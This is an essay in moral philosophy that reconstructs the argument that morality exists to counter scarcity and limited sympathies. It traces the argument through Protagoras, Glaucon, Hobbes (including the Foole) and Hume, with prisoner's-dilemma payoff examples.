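# Limited Sympathies and Scarce Resources as the Problem Morality Exists to Solve

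## The claim and the six steps of its argument

A functional account of morality explains it by identifying the problem it solves or the job it does. On one old and persistent version, the problem is practical. People want more than there is, and they have limited sympathies, meaning that they care mostly about themselves and a few people close to them. Left to their inclinations, they fight over what there is and fail to work together even when doing so would leave all of them better off. On this view, moral rules (keep your word, leave other people's property alone) and moral dispositions such as fairness restrain people, and that restraint is the point of having a morality.

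Five authors matter most to the history of the idea. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, tells a story in which people gather in cities for safety and then wrong one another until Zeus sends them justice and a sense of shame. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in a state of war. David Hume, in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), explained the virtue of justice by scarce goods and limited generosity. The Oxford philosopher G. J. Warnock extended this explanation to all moral evaluation in *The Object of Morality* (1971). Urmson (1971), in a review titled *James Urmson on morality*, summarized the book's thesis as bettering the human lot by overcoming "the selfishness and limited sympathies of amoral man". The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1977) treated morality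 as a device with a function in *Ethics*, and gave one chapter the same title as Warnock's book.

The five do not all make the same claim. Hume's explanation, for instance, covers the virtues that depend on human convention, justice above all. He thought that people approve of kindness and moderation without any such contrivance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains. Nor does any of them lay the argument out in numbered steps. Put together from the parts they more or less share, it runs like this:

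1. Beings live together, and can help or harm each other.
2. They want more than there is.
3. Each cares more for itself and its kin than for others.
4. Unrestrained choice therefore brings conflict and lost cooperation.
5. Shared rules and dispositions reduce that harm.
6. Providing those rules and dispositions is what morality is for.

The steps refer to beings rather than humans because the argument doesn't depend on species. Warnock held a similar view about who can be a moral agent. According to Lawrence Moonan's review *The Object of Morality by G. J. Warnock*, he thought it depended on being rational in a certain sense, whatever one's biology.

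Humans seem to fit the description unusually well. Hume wrote in *Of the origin of justice and property* that nature seems at first sight to have treated no animal more cruelly than humans, giving them "numberless wants and necessities" but only "slender means" of meeting them.

Limited concern (step 3) is a weaker claim than selfishness, which critics of the argument sometimes miss. In the same section of the *Treatise* (reprinted by Standard Ebooks), Hume described parents who spend most of what they have on their families and keep the smallest portion for themselves. He thought this generosity did human nature credit but was almost as bad for large societies as the narrowest selfishness, because each person still cares most about relations and acquaintances, and so people's passions, and then their actions, conflict. Two fathers who want the same field for their children will quarrel over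 it even if neither wants anything for himself. So a reader who finds Hobbes too bleak about human motives, as Hume did, can still accept step 3. On Hume's picture, people without organised society would care for their friends and cooperate with them, but cooperation would break down beyond that circle.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Limited concern for others doesn't obviously lead sensible people to a bad outcome, since they can see that fighting leaves them worse off and could choose to stop. The standard model of how things go wrong anyway is the prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

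The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two bank robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences for firearms possession. The entry stipulates that both robbers care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare, so limited concern is part of the set-up.

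Scarcity is easier to see in another case. Suppose that two households share a spring in a dry summer. Each can keep to half the water (cooperate) or pump as much as it can at night (defect). Score each household by how well it fares over the summer, with its own score first:

| | The neighbours cooperate | The neighbours defect |
|---|---|---|
| The household cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| The household defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

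If the neighbours keep to their half, a household gets 5 by pumping and 3 by restraint. If the neighbours pump, it gets 1 by pumping and 0 by restraint. Pumping brings more either way, so the household doesn't need to guess what the neighbours will do. The neighbours face the same payoffs and reason the same way, so both households pump and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

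An agreement to share doesn't fix this by itself, because each of the two households still does better by breaking it, whether or not the other keeps it.

Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (for defecting alone, here 5), reward (for joint cooperation, 3), punishment (for joint defection, 1) and sucker (for cooperating alone, 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the basic model the numbers only rank the outcomes. Payoffs of 100, 4, 3 and 2 would produce the same dilemma, because temptation would still be highest, followed by reward, punishment and sucker.

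The numbers for the spring record how each household itself fares. To predict from them that both will pump, we also have to assume that each household chooses entirely, or almost entirely, by how it fares itself. A household that cared about the neighbours' summer as much as its own would weigh both households' results. Step 3 supplies the assumption, and without it the table doesn't predict what anyone will do.

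The dilemma models lost cooperation, but step 4 also includes plain conflict, in which one party takes what another already has. This requires goods that can change hands. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explain Hume's point that nobody can take away a person's inner satisfactions, and injuring someone's body does the attacker no good, but a thief can take possessions intact. Many conflicts over possessions, though not necessarily all, have the structure shown in the table, with theft in place of pumping.

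The same example shows how a rule or disposition could help (step 5), if the numbers are now treated as amounts and not just as a ranking. Suppose anyone who pumps at night loses 3, whether from guilt or from the village's contempt. Defecting alone then brings 2, which is less than the 3 from joint cooperation, and defecting alongside the neighbours brings −2, which is less than the 0 from cooperating alone. Each household now does better by keeping to its half whatever the other does, as it would with any loss above 2. Both households get 3, and neither incurs the loss because neither pumps at night.

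But a magistrate's fine or a lock on the pump would reduce the harm just as well as guilt. This shows a gap between steps 5 and 6. Even if morality reduces the harm, it doesn't follow that this is its purpose, or that this distinguishes it from other things that reduce the harm. Warnock's formula was that moral evaluation must contribute to "the amelioration of the human predicament", and Moonan replied that cookery books do that too. Warnock had already offered part of an answer, arguing that good dispositions lead people to prevent chaos where coercion might fail, such as at the spring at night, when nobody is enforcing the rules. But this explains only what moral dispositions are good at, and someone who doubts that morality has a purpose at all could accept it.

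### Two senses of sympathy

The word "sympathy" is confusing here because the authors use it in different senses. In Warnock's phrase "limited sympathies" it means concern, which is wanting things to go well for someone and being ready to act on it. Don Locke, in *The Object of Morality, and the Obligation to Keep a Promise*, describes Warnock's moral virtues as dispositions that counteract the natural limits of sympathy in this sense.

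Sympathy in Hume's sense is a psychological mechanism by which one person comes to feel what another feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to what we now call empathy and explains how it works. An onlooker sees a patient's frightened face, or just the instruments a surgeon has laid out for the operation, and forms an idea of the patient's fear. Like everyone, the onlooker also always has an extremely vivid impression of himself. Because the patient resembles him and is close by, some of that vividness passes to the idea of the fear. Hume held that ideas differ from impressions only in how vivid they are, so when the idea becomes vivid enough, it turns into an impression and the onlooker is actually afraid.

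None of this amounts to caring about the patient. The onlooker might comfort her, or he might leave the room to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. A good surgeon can want very much for her to recover without sharing any of her fear.

Limited concern and sympathy have different roles in Hume's theory. Confined generosity, his name for benevolence that reaches family and friends more than strangers, is part of what makes rules of justice necessary. Sympathy explains why people approve of the rules once they have them, because it lets them share in the pleasure of everyone who benefits, including strangers, even when their own interest is not at stake. Sympathy in Hume's sense is also uneven. People share the feelings of those who are like them, or near them, much more strongly than the feelings of others, and Hume thought that we correct for this by judging character from a common point of view.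 But step 3 is a claim about concern, so showing that humans readily pick up the feelings of strangers would not refute it.

### Mutual advantage and amelioration

Step 5 does not specify whose harm the rules are supposed to reduce. On the mutual-advantage version of the account, morality serves those who gain from each other's restraint. On the amelioration version, it serves anyone who can suffer from the predicament, including those who can give nothing in return.

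The two versions agree about the two households at the spring. Each household gives up its chance of 5 and gets 3 where it would otherwise have got 1, and each also suffers less. The versions disagree about an old man who lives alone downstream. He has no pump, no goods to trade and no friends who would take revenge for him, and neither household cares about him. If the households agree to split all the water and leave his stream dry, they have wronged him on the amelioration version, because he can go thirsty. But they have broken no rule that morality exists to provide on the mutual-advantage version, because his restraint is worth nothing to them and they therefore gain nothing by restraining themselves for his sake.

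The prisoner's dilemma alone can't settle which version is right, because the model above has two players with the same moves and payoffs, and the old man isn't one of them. Much depends on how one reads step 1. If it makes the ability to help or harm others a condition for having moral claims, the old man has none. If it only describes how most people live, he is an unusual case of the same predicament.

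Hobbes's argument is the closest of the five to mutual advantage, since people in it accept restraint in order to benefit from the restraint of others. Warnock clearly doesn't base moral claims on mutual advantage. In the words that Moonan quotes, what gives someone a claim to moral respect is "the capability of suffering the ills of the predicament". Moonan asked whether his golf putter would then have a claim, given that he could smash it in a temper. This objection is weak, since a putter can't suffer. A better one is that Warnock's argument begins with people who need each other's restraint, so it has to explain why the strong should care about someone whose restraint they don't need.

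### Purpose, origin and truth

In every version, step 6 is a claim about what morality is for, which is easily confused with a claim about how morality arose. Curry makes a claim about origins in *Morality as Natural History*. He argues that evolutionary theory leads us to expect animals to be social and sometimes altruistic. He sorts cooperation into four types (altruism towards kin, coordination to mutual advantage, reciprocity and the resolution of conflicts) and gives examples of adaptations for them in other species. If he is right, that helps to explain where some of the dispositions in step 5 came from. But something can arise for one reason and later serve another purpose. For example, a rule that began as a priest's superstition might now keep two villages from fighting over a well. The word "function" also has several senses, only some of which are about history.

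The authors don't always keep purpose and origin apart. In the extract *Justice and Property*, Hume writes, in his most famous sentence on the subject, that justice "derives its origin" only from "the selfishness and confin'd generosity of men", along with nature's scanty provision. Taken literally, that is about where justice comes from. Just before it, though, he calls the conventions of justice a remedy for certain inconveniences, which is about what they are for. Mackie wrote about evolution in a separate paper, *The Law of the Jungle*, which starts from Kipling's wolves. Their law is a set of principles for cooperating in a pack, not the free-for-all that people now mean by the phrase.

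The word "morality" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense, which refers to the codes that societies or groups put forward, from a normative sense, which refers to the code that people would have reason to accept under suitable conditions. Suppose a society forbids marriage between castes, and the ban causes misery and prevents no conflict. The ban is evidence against step 6 if that step is about actual codes, but if it is about the code people would have reason to accept, a defender of the argument can simply call the ban a bad rule. The normative reading is easier to defend but explains less about the moralities people actually have.

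Whether moral judgments are true is a further question. Warnock thought there are some moral truths and some moral knowledge. Mackie denied that there are objective values and thought people have to make morality because they can't discover it. Despite this disagreement, they could more or less agree on step 6.

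## Insecurity without shared restraint in Protagoras and Hobbes

The earliest version of the argument appears in a dispute about education. In Plato's *Protagoras*, translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1924, Protagoras charges fees for making people better, and Socrates doubts that anyone can teach virtue. Socrates says that good men often fail to pass it on to their sons, and that the Athenians let anybody speak about how to run the city, though they listen only to experts on questions of craftsmanship. Protagoras answers with a fable because he thinks it will be more agreeable than a lecture.

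In the fable, the gods ask two brothers, Prometheus and Epimetheus, to equip the newly made animals. Epimetheus distributes abilities so that no species will die out. Some animals get strength and others speed, small ones get wings or burrows, and prey animals have many young. By the time he reaches humans, he has nothing left. Prometheus finds them naked and unarmed, so he steals fire and skill in the crafts from Hephaestus and Athena to give to them. He can't get them civic wisdom, because Zeus keeps it in his citadel.

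Humans can now build houses, make clothes and feed themselves. But they live scattered, and wild beasts kill them because they lack the civic art, which includes the art of war. They gather in cities for safety, but wrong each other there because they still lack the civic art, so they scatter and begin to die again. Zeus fears that the species will perish and sends Hermes to bring them *aidos*, which is respect for others or a sense of shame before them, and *dike*, which is justice.

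Hermes asks whether he should distribute these gifts like the crafts, where one doctor is enough for many patients. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because there can't be cities if only a few people have them. He adds a law that anyone who cannot share in them must die. Protagoras doesn't explain why a few experts in justice wouldn't be enough, but presumably it's because patients can get well without knowing any medicine, while one perfectly honest man in a city doesn't make people safer if their neighbours steal.

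Protagoras thinks this explains why the Athenians let everyone speak about public affairs. He also observes that people think it sensible for a bad flute player to admit he plays badly, but think a man mad if he tells the public that he is unjust. They say everyone should claim to be just, whether he is or not.

### Teaching and punishment

Protagoras denies that people are born just, though the myth makes it sound that way. If they were, he would have nothing to teach. Nobody scolds or punishes a person for being ugly or small, he says, because these things come by nature or luck. People do get angry at injustice and punish it, so they must think justice comes from practice and teaching. The easiest way to reconcile this with the myth is to treat Zeus's gift as a capacity that upbringing has to develop, though Protagoras doesn't put it that way.

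Protagoras thinks that a reasonable person punishes to deter the offender and anyone who is watching, since the past wrong can't be undone and only a wild beast takes revenge for its own sake. Teaching starts in early childhood and continues throughout life. Nurses and parents tell a small child that one act is just and another unjust, and if the child disobeys, they use threats and blows, as if straightening a warped piece of wood. Schoolmasters make children learn poems about good men by heart, and music teachers work on their self-restraint. After school, the city continues the teaching through its laws, which he compares to the faint lines that a writing-master draws for beginners to follow.

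To explain why good men have bad sons, Protagoras asks Socrates to imagine a city that could survive only if everyone played the flute. All the citizens would teach each other eagerly, but because talent varies, the best players' sons would be no more likely than other people's to turn out best. Even the poor players would be good compared with people who had never learned to play. Likewise, he says, the most unjust person in Athens would look like an expert in justice next to people with no education, courts or laws.

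In this passage Protagoras also explains that people teach morality so generously because they benefit from their neighbours' justice. This gives each citizen a good reason to want the others to be just and to pretend to be just himself, but not yet a reason to be just when he could safely cheat.

### Glaucon's compact

In Plato's *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation, Glaucon presses this point by setting out a theory of justice that he says he doesn't believe but keeps hearing, and that he wants Socrates to refute properly. According to the theory, it is naturally good to do wrong and bad to suffer it, but the harm of suffering wrong is greater than the benefit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and can't get the benefit without the harm, decide that it is in their interest to agree to do neither. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best outcome, which is to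 wrong others and get away with it, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no chance of revenge. This ranking resembles the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

A compact like this does not benefit someone who can do wrong with impunity, and on this theory he would be mad to agree to it. It also does little for those too weak to threaten anybody. Glaucon illustrates the first point with a story about a shepherd in Lydia who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it inwards. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. If there were two such rings, Glaucon says, and a just man wore one and an unjust man the other, both would behave the same way. Everyone would praise a man who refused to use his ring, but only because they feared suffering injustice themselves, and privately they would think him a fool.

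Shorey notes that the *Protagoras* also suggests a social contract, "without the immoral application". The comparison is loose, because the people in the myth band together but never agree on any rules. Zeus gives them respect and justice as dispositions, and nothing in the story suggests that they would drop them if they could. For Glaucon's people, justice is only a policy that makes sense while they are weak. It's an open question whether someone who had been through the long Athenian upbringing that Protagoras describes would refuse to use the ring of invisibility, though Glaucon's theory assumes that nobody would.

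### Why equals fight

Hobbes in effect denies that anyone has such a ring. *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of his *Leviathan*, opens by claiming that people are roughly equal, so nobody is strong enough to ignore the resistance or help of others. Some people are obviously stronger, but the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Hobbes finds people even more equal in mind than in body. As evidence, he jokes that everyone seems content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution.

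Hobbes thinks equality leads to conflict, even though nobody can count on winning. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so if two of them want something they can't both have, neither backs down and they become enemies. This is competition, the first of his three causes of conflict.

The second is distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence. Someone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it, along with his liberty or his life. The new owners then face the same danger from the next invaders. The safest course for everyone is to strike first and keep going until nobody is left who could threaten them. Hobbes adds that some people conquer for pleasure, beyond what their safety requires. Even people who would be happy to stay within modest bounds then have to expand, because they couldn't hold out against these conquerors for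 long by defence alone.

Distrust works differently from the dilemma at the spring. Suppose that two households have more grain than they can eat, and neither wants anything that belongs to the other. They can each stay at home or attack, and one household's results look like this:

| | The neighbours stay at home | The neighbours attack |
|---|---|---|
| The household stays at home | 4 | −10 |
| The household attacks | 3 | −2 |

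If the neighbours stay at home, the household does better by staying at home too, so there is no temptation like the one to pump water at night. But if the neighbours attack, it is much better to be fighting already than to be asleep. If *q* is the chance that the neighbours attack, staying at home brings 4 − 14*q* on average and attacking brings 3 − 5*q*, so staying at home is better only if *q* is below one in nine. A household that would much prefer peace should therefore attack if it thinks the risk is higher than that. The neighbours can do the same sum, which gives the household another reason to worry about them.

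Glory is the third cause. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" if they take it as a sign of contempt.

Hobbes concludes that people are at war whenever no common power keeps them in awe. He says that war lasts for as long as people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if they aren't constantly fighting. He compares this to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody farms, builds or trades under these conditions, because nobody can count on keeping the results. He reminds readers who doubt this that they lock their doors at night, and lock their chests even against their own children and servants, although they have laws and officers to protect them.

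Hobbes didn't believe that the whole world had ever been in a state of war without a common power. His examples include civil wars and the relations between kings, who watch each other from behind forts and guns. But he admits that the kings' hostility doesn't make individuals miserable in the same way, because it protects their subjects' industry. So on his account, the lack of a common power isn't always a disaster. The outcome also depends on how well the parties can protect themselves and keep working.

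### Terms of peace

Hobbes thinks people can escape war partly through their passions (fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life) and partly through reason, which they can use to find terms they could agree on. He calls these terms laws of nature. *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, his next chapter, starts from the right of people at war to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. This gives everyone a right to everything, even to other people's bodies, and nobody is safe while it lasts. The first law is therefore to seek peace where there is some hope of getting it, and to defend oneself where there isn't. The second is to give up the right to everything, if others will do so too, and to keep only as much liberty against others as one would allow them against oneself.

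*Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter, adds that people must keep their covenants, which are agreements that leave at least one side to perform later. Hobbes says agreements are otherwise empty words. He then lists many further laws, many of which address one of the three causes of conflict. To limit competition, people should share what they can't divide, take turns with it or draw lots for it. To reduce distrust, they should forgive those who repent and take their disputes to an arbitrator with no stake in the result. To restrain glory, they must not show contempt for anyone and must acknowledge others as their natural equals. Hobbes also agrees with Protagoras that punishment should aim to correct the offender or guide others, never just to repay past harm.

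Hobbes's laws of nature always bind people to want peace, but not always to act on that desire. He says that someone who was modest and kept his promises where nobody else did would only "make himself a prey to others". Even agreements don't help much there. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow, so any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. Some people keep their word out of pride, but Hobbes thinks they are too rare to rely on, so he relies on fear instead.

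Hobbes concludes that there has to be a power that everyone fears. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he argues that people can create one only by agreeing with each other to hand their power to one man or one assembly, the sovereign, and to treat the sovereign's acts as their own. He considers the objection that bees and ants live together without government. He answers that their common good is the same as their private good, so each creature serves the whole by following its own inclination, whereas humans compete for honour and enjoy what they have mainly by comparing themselves with others.

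Hobbes's sovereign supports morality rather than replacing it. The laws of nature describe how to live in peace, and the sovereign makes it safe to follow them. Hobbes says in the same chapter that if a great many people would keep these laws without a common power, they wouldn't need a government at all. Protagoras also has the city punish offenders, but he relies far more on upbringing.

### The Foole

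Hobbes knew that someone would raise the problem of the ring against him. He gives the objection to a character called the Foole, who says that there is no such thing as justice. *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg, 2010) points out that the Foole's words paraphrase a psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God.

The Foole grants that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable. If everyone is responsible for his own survival and contentment, why should anyone keep a covenant when breaking it would serve those ends? His boldest example is a man who could win a kingdom by injustice and would then be too powerful for anyone to punish.

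Hobbes first sets aside cases where neither side has any security that the other will perform, because then there is no binding covenant to break. The hard cases are those where the other party has already performed, or where some power can force the Foole to perform. Hobbes gives two reasons for keeping the covenant even here. First, if someone does what he could foresee would probably destroy him, and an accident saves him, he was still a fool to do it. Second, nobody can survive a state of war without confederates, and a man who declares it reasonable to deceive those who help him can't expect anyone to take him in. If a group does accept or keep him, it does so by mistake, and he can't reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes. Similarly, a man who tries to seize a kingdom can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does succeed, he teaches others to overthrow him in the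 same way.

Hobbes's argument is weakest where he writes that a man who breaks his covenant thereby "declares" that he thinks it reasonable to do so, because someone who cheats in secret declares nothing. Other people's mistakes are also sometimes predictable. Suppose that belonging to a confederacy is worth 100 to the Foole, that one secret breach would bring him another 10, and that he loses everything if his confederates find out. Breaking the covenant then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of discovery is below one in eleven. A worse punishment would lower that threshold, but no finite punishment would lower it to zero. Hobbes can say that people overrate their ability to hide things. This is true, and it makes honesty a good policy for most people most of the time, but it doesn't show that a breach is always against reason.

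This puts the Foole in the same position as Glaucon's shepherd. Gauthier (1982), in *Three against Justice*, grouped the two with Hume's "sensible knave", and Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, built a combined character who can commit injustice unseen, as the shepherd does. Some commentators have tried to rescue Hobbes's reply. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* finds his arguments unclear and rejects the reconstructions by Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, but still defends his conclusion that it is rational to keep covenants. Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, thinks the reply seems wrong as a claim that breaking a promise never pays, but makes sense as a half-developed claim about the prudence of binding oneself. The general idea of self-binding is that people who have made themselves unable to cheat are welcome in groups that would turn a cheat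 away, though this helps only if others can tell them from people who are pretending.

Hobbes's Foole doesn't refute the functional account's claim that the purpose of keeping covenants is peace. He depends on most people keeping theirs, since otherwise he would have nothing to exploit. He is a more serious problem for the mutual-advantage version of the account, on which each person accepts restraint because it benefits them. The practice as a whole can benefit everyone, including the Foole, while a particular act of restraint requires him to give something up and brings him nothing in return.

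### Conflict amid plenty

Mackie drew on Plato and Hobbes as well as Hume, and there is good evidence that Protagoras and Hobbes were forerunners of the argument. In Protagoras's myth, Zeus sends respect and justice so that cities will have order and ties of friendship. Hobbes is more explicit. He complains in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* that earlier moral philosophers listed the right virtues but didn't see that they are good as "the means of peaceable, sociable, and comfortable living". This is very nearly step 6 of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that commentators disagree about whether his laws of nature are prudential advice, commands from God or some other kind of moral requirement. On any of these readings, Hobbes thinks the virtues are good because they lead to peace.

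The earlier steps fit less well. Protagoras says that the crafts gave humans enough help with food, but that they lacked the strength to fight off beasts. Once they live together, they wrong each other because they lack the civic art, and he doesn't mention any shortage or any preference for one's own family. Perhaps people who wrong each other must want something they can't all have, but that is a guess about what he left out. His aim, after all, was to show that virtue can be taught. Plato also wrote the speech, so we can't be certain how much of it the historical Protagoras would have accepted.

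Hobbes's account includes something like limited sympathies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument needs only people who have local affections, limited benevolence and a tendency to be partial, and most scholars now reject the older reading that he thought people act only for their own good. Some of his remarks do sound like that reading. In chapter 14 of Leviathan, for example, he says that the object of everyone's voluntary acts is some good to himself.

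Scarcity is harder to find in Hobbes's account, except as a cause of competition. The two households with more grain than they need have nothing to compete for, but they may still go to war. Glory doesn't depend on scarcity either. Hobbes says in chapter 17 that man is "most troublesome, when he is most at ease", because that is when he likes to show off his wisdom and tell the government what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists disagreements about religion and morality among Hobbes's sources of conflict, and abundance wouldn't settle those.

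A defender could reply that honour is scarce too, since not everyone can be above everyone else. That's true, but it stretches the idea of scarcity a long way. People can ease a shortage of grain by growing more or sharing it under rules, but no increase in supply or rule for sharing could give everyone the highest place. If every incompatible desire counts as scarcity, step 2 means only that people who fight want incompatible things, and it no longer explains why they fight.

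Hobbes comes closest to the problem of scarce goods in his fifth law, which tells people to accommodate each other. A man who insists on keeping things that he doesn't need, and that others do need, is to be thrown out of society, as builders throw out an awkward stone that takes up too much room in a wall. Hobbes reasons that everyone will do what he must to stay alive, so someone who obstructs others for the sake of luxuries is to blame for the war that follows.

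## Scarcity and confined generosity in Hume

Scarcity is essential to Hume's account of justice, whereas Hobbes could explain a war even between households that had plenty. In Part 2 of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume asks how people came to establish rules of justice and, separately, why they think it virtuous to follow them.

Hume starts with what people gain by living together. Someone who works alone is weak, never gets very good at anything because he has to do everything, and has nobody to help him if he fails. In a society people combine their strength, divide up the work and help each other through bad luck. But people who had never lived in one couldn't have worked out these benefits by reasoning alone. Hume's explanation is that sexual attraction brings couples together, concern for their children keeps them together, and the children learn the value of company by growing up in a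 family. He therefore thinks humans have always lived in some kind of society. He calls the state of nature "a mere philosophical fiction", though he allows philosophers to use it to work out what the passions would do without guidance from the understanding.

### Why possessions cause the trouble

Family life teaches people to cooperate, but it also gives them a stronger motive to compete for goods. Hume thought that few people love any one person more than themselves, but that in most people the kind affections, added together, outweigh the selfish ones. Suppose a man gives his own welfare a weight of 10, that of his wife and each of his two children a weight of 6, and a stranger's a weight of 1. A field that would benefit each member of his family equally is worth 28 to him, while the same benefit to a neighbour's family of four is worth only 4. If he lived alone and cared about nobody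 else, the field would be worth 10 to him and the neighbours' loss would not matter to him. Having a family makes him much kinder, but it also gives him a stronger motive to take the field.

Hume says that these clashing affections do harm mainly because possessions, unlike the advantages of mind and body, are both scarce and easy to take. If possessions were scarce but could never change hands, people might envy each other but would have nothing to steal. Stealing would also be pointless if possessions were plentiful. But Hume overlooks slavery when he claims that nobody gains by depriving others of their bodily advantages. A slave-owner gains a great deal by taking the use of other people's strength.

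He also thinks that greed does far more damage than the other passions. Vanity makes people sociable, and envy and revenge arise only occasionally, against particular people. But the desire to get goods for ourselves and those close to us is "insatiable, perpetual, universal, and directly destructive of society". Hobbes, who listed glory as one of the three causes of war, would have disagreed. Hume even says that once people have settled who owns what, little or nothing remains to be done for perfect harmony. This is hard to believe, since Europeans had fought over religion for generations, but his explanation of property doesn't depend on it.

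According to Hume, ordinary moral feeling can't solve the problem because it is itself partial. People judge each other's affections by how strong such affections usually are, so they blame a man who cares only about his family, but also one who puts a stranger before his family. Before there are any rules of justice, then, people's moral ideas reinforce their partiality. Some of morality therefore makes the conflict worse, which is awkward for anyone who reads the whole functional account into Hume.

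### How far benevolence reaches

Commentators disagree about how limited Hume's "confined generosity" is. Vitz (2002), in *Hume and the Limits of Benevolence*, distinguishes its scope (whom a person can feel benevolence towards) from its degree (how strongly). Nicholas Capaldi restricts the scope to family and friends, and Terence Penelhum adds fellow citizens. Páll Árdal thinks it can include anyone. Vitz argues that it includes every conscious, thinking creature, even animals, and that only the degree is limited.

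The best evidence that Hume thinks benevolence can extend to strangers is in his examples. He says that if he saw a stranger asleep in a field, about to be trampled by horses, he would immediately run to help. He also describes the benevolence people feel for a wretched beggar, or for the inhabitants of a city in ashes. The main evidence on the other side is his statement that there is no such passion as "the love of mankind, merely as such". Vitz answers that Hume denies only that we love people just because they are human, and that a stranger's suffering can still move us.

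Vitz gives two reasons why benevolence seldom reaches beyond a narrow circle. Sympathy is uneven, so a woman who finds her mother and a stranger equally hurt in an accident will feel more for her mother. People also spend their lives in one place and rarely meet anyone from outside it.

Vitz's reading seems right, because a narrow scope for benevolence couldn't explain why the man runs to help the sleeping stranger who is about to be trampled. It also fits Hume's argument about justice, which says that benevolence to strangers is too weak to counterbalance the love of gain. This implies that people have some benevolence to strangers. Thieves also don't usually see their victims in immediate physical danger, as the man sees the stranger.

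### A convention without a promise

Since neither affection nor ordinary moral feeling helps, people have to create a remedy. They need to make possessions as secure as the advantages of mind and body, and Hume thinks they can do this only if everyone leaves everyone else's possessions alone.

Hume thinks that the first rules can't rest on a covenant like Hobbes's, because promising itself depends on convention. Instead, each person notices that it would be in his interest to leave another's goods alone, provided the other does the same. Once both have made this known to each other, they act accordingly. Hume compares them to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised each other anything. He adds that languages develop in the same way, as did the use of gold and silver as money. The rule about possessions also grows slowly, as people repeatedly suffer from breaches of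 it and come to expect that others have learned the same lesson.

The rowers show how people can act together without promises, but they face less temptation than people with possessions do. If one rower stops pulling, the boat turns in a circle and he gets nowhere either. A thief, by contrast, may do best when everyone else is honest. To deal with this temptation, Hume needs the part of his account about experience. Suppose the two households share the spring for many summers, and one night of pumping ends all cooperation afterwards. A household that cheats in the first summer gets 5 that summer and 1 in each later summer, while two honest households get 3 each every summer. The cheat is level with an honest household after two summers (6 each) and behind after three (7 against 9). So if the households expect to go on sharing the spring, and each can see what the other does, interest alone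 may be enough to keep them honest.

Hume says that the ideas of property, right and obligation arise only after the convention. He defines property as the goods that the rules of society secure to someone. He claims that people in a state of nature would have had no property, and he distinguishes this from saying that they would have been allowed to violate each other's property.

On this account the love of gain restrains itself, because people end up with more by preserving society than by grabbing whatever they can. Hume concludes that only people's "sagacity or folly" matters here, not whether human nature is good or wicked.

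Hume admits that particular acts of justice can do harm. When a good man returns a great fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot, the public loses. An honest act can also ruin the person who does it. But Hume says the whole system of rules benefits everyone, because without it society would dissolve and leave people worse off than anyone is now. This argument compares having rules with having none. It doesn't show that one breach would bring society down, so it doesn't answer Hobbes's Foole. It also doesn't show that a man with no land does better under the existing rules than he would under others.

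### From interest to virtue

Interest explains why people set up the rules, but not why they think well of a person who keeps them. Hume thinks this approval develops in a second stage. In a small group, people can easily see that breaking the rules leads to disorder, and interest is enough to keep them honest. When society grows to the size of a tribe or nation, they often lose sight of the disorder their own violations cause, and prefer a smaller gain that is closer to hand. But they still notice when someone wrongs them. They even dislike injustice that happens far away and can't affect them, because they feel the victims' distress through sympathy in Hume's sense. For Hume, regarding an action as a vice is feeling displeasure at it when considering it in general. People then apply the same standard to themselves, partly out of habit and partly because they pick up other people's feelings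 about them.

Hume says that sympathy is "too weak to controul our passions", so it wouldn't keep anyone honest by itself. He credits much of people's honesty to politicians who praise justice, parents who teach it to small children, and the fear of losing one's reputation. Protagoras said something similar about Athens. But Hume denies that politicians could have invented the difference between virtue and vice from nothing, because people who had no moral feelings to begin with wouldn't understand the word "honourable".

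Adam Smith thought this was bad psychology. In *Parents, Politicians, and the Public*, Collison reports Smith's objection that citizens approve of a just punishment without thinking about the abstract public interest every time. Collison replies that Smith overlooked some of the causes Hume relies on. Hume gives a fairly good answer of this kind in his later work, where he says that people are so used to blaming injustice that they often do it without thinking about the consequences.

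A more difficult problem is what motivates the honest man who returns the miser's fortune. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (Sayre-McCord, 2014) explains that Hume needs an answer because he holds that when we praise an action, we are really praising the motive behind it. That motive can't originally be a wish to do the virtuous thing, because we would first have to know what makes the action virtuous, and the explanation would be circular. Kind acts have another motive, the desire to help. But none of the obvious motives explains why the man returns the fortune, since he may lose by it, he may dislike the miser, and the public is worse off.

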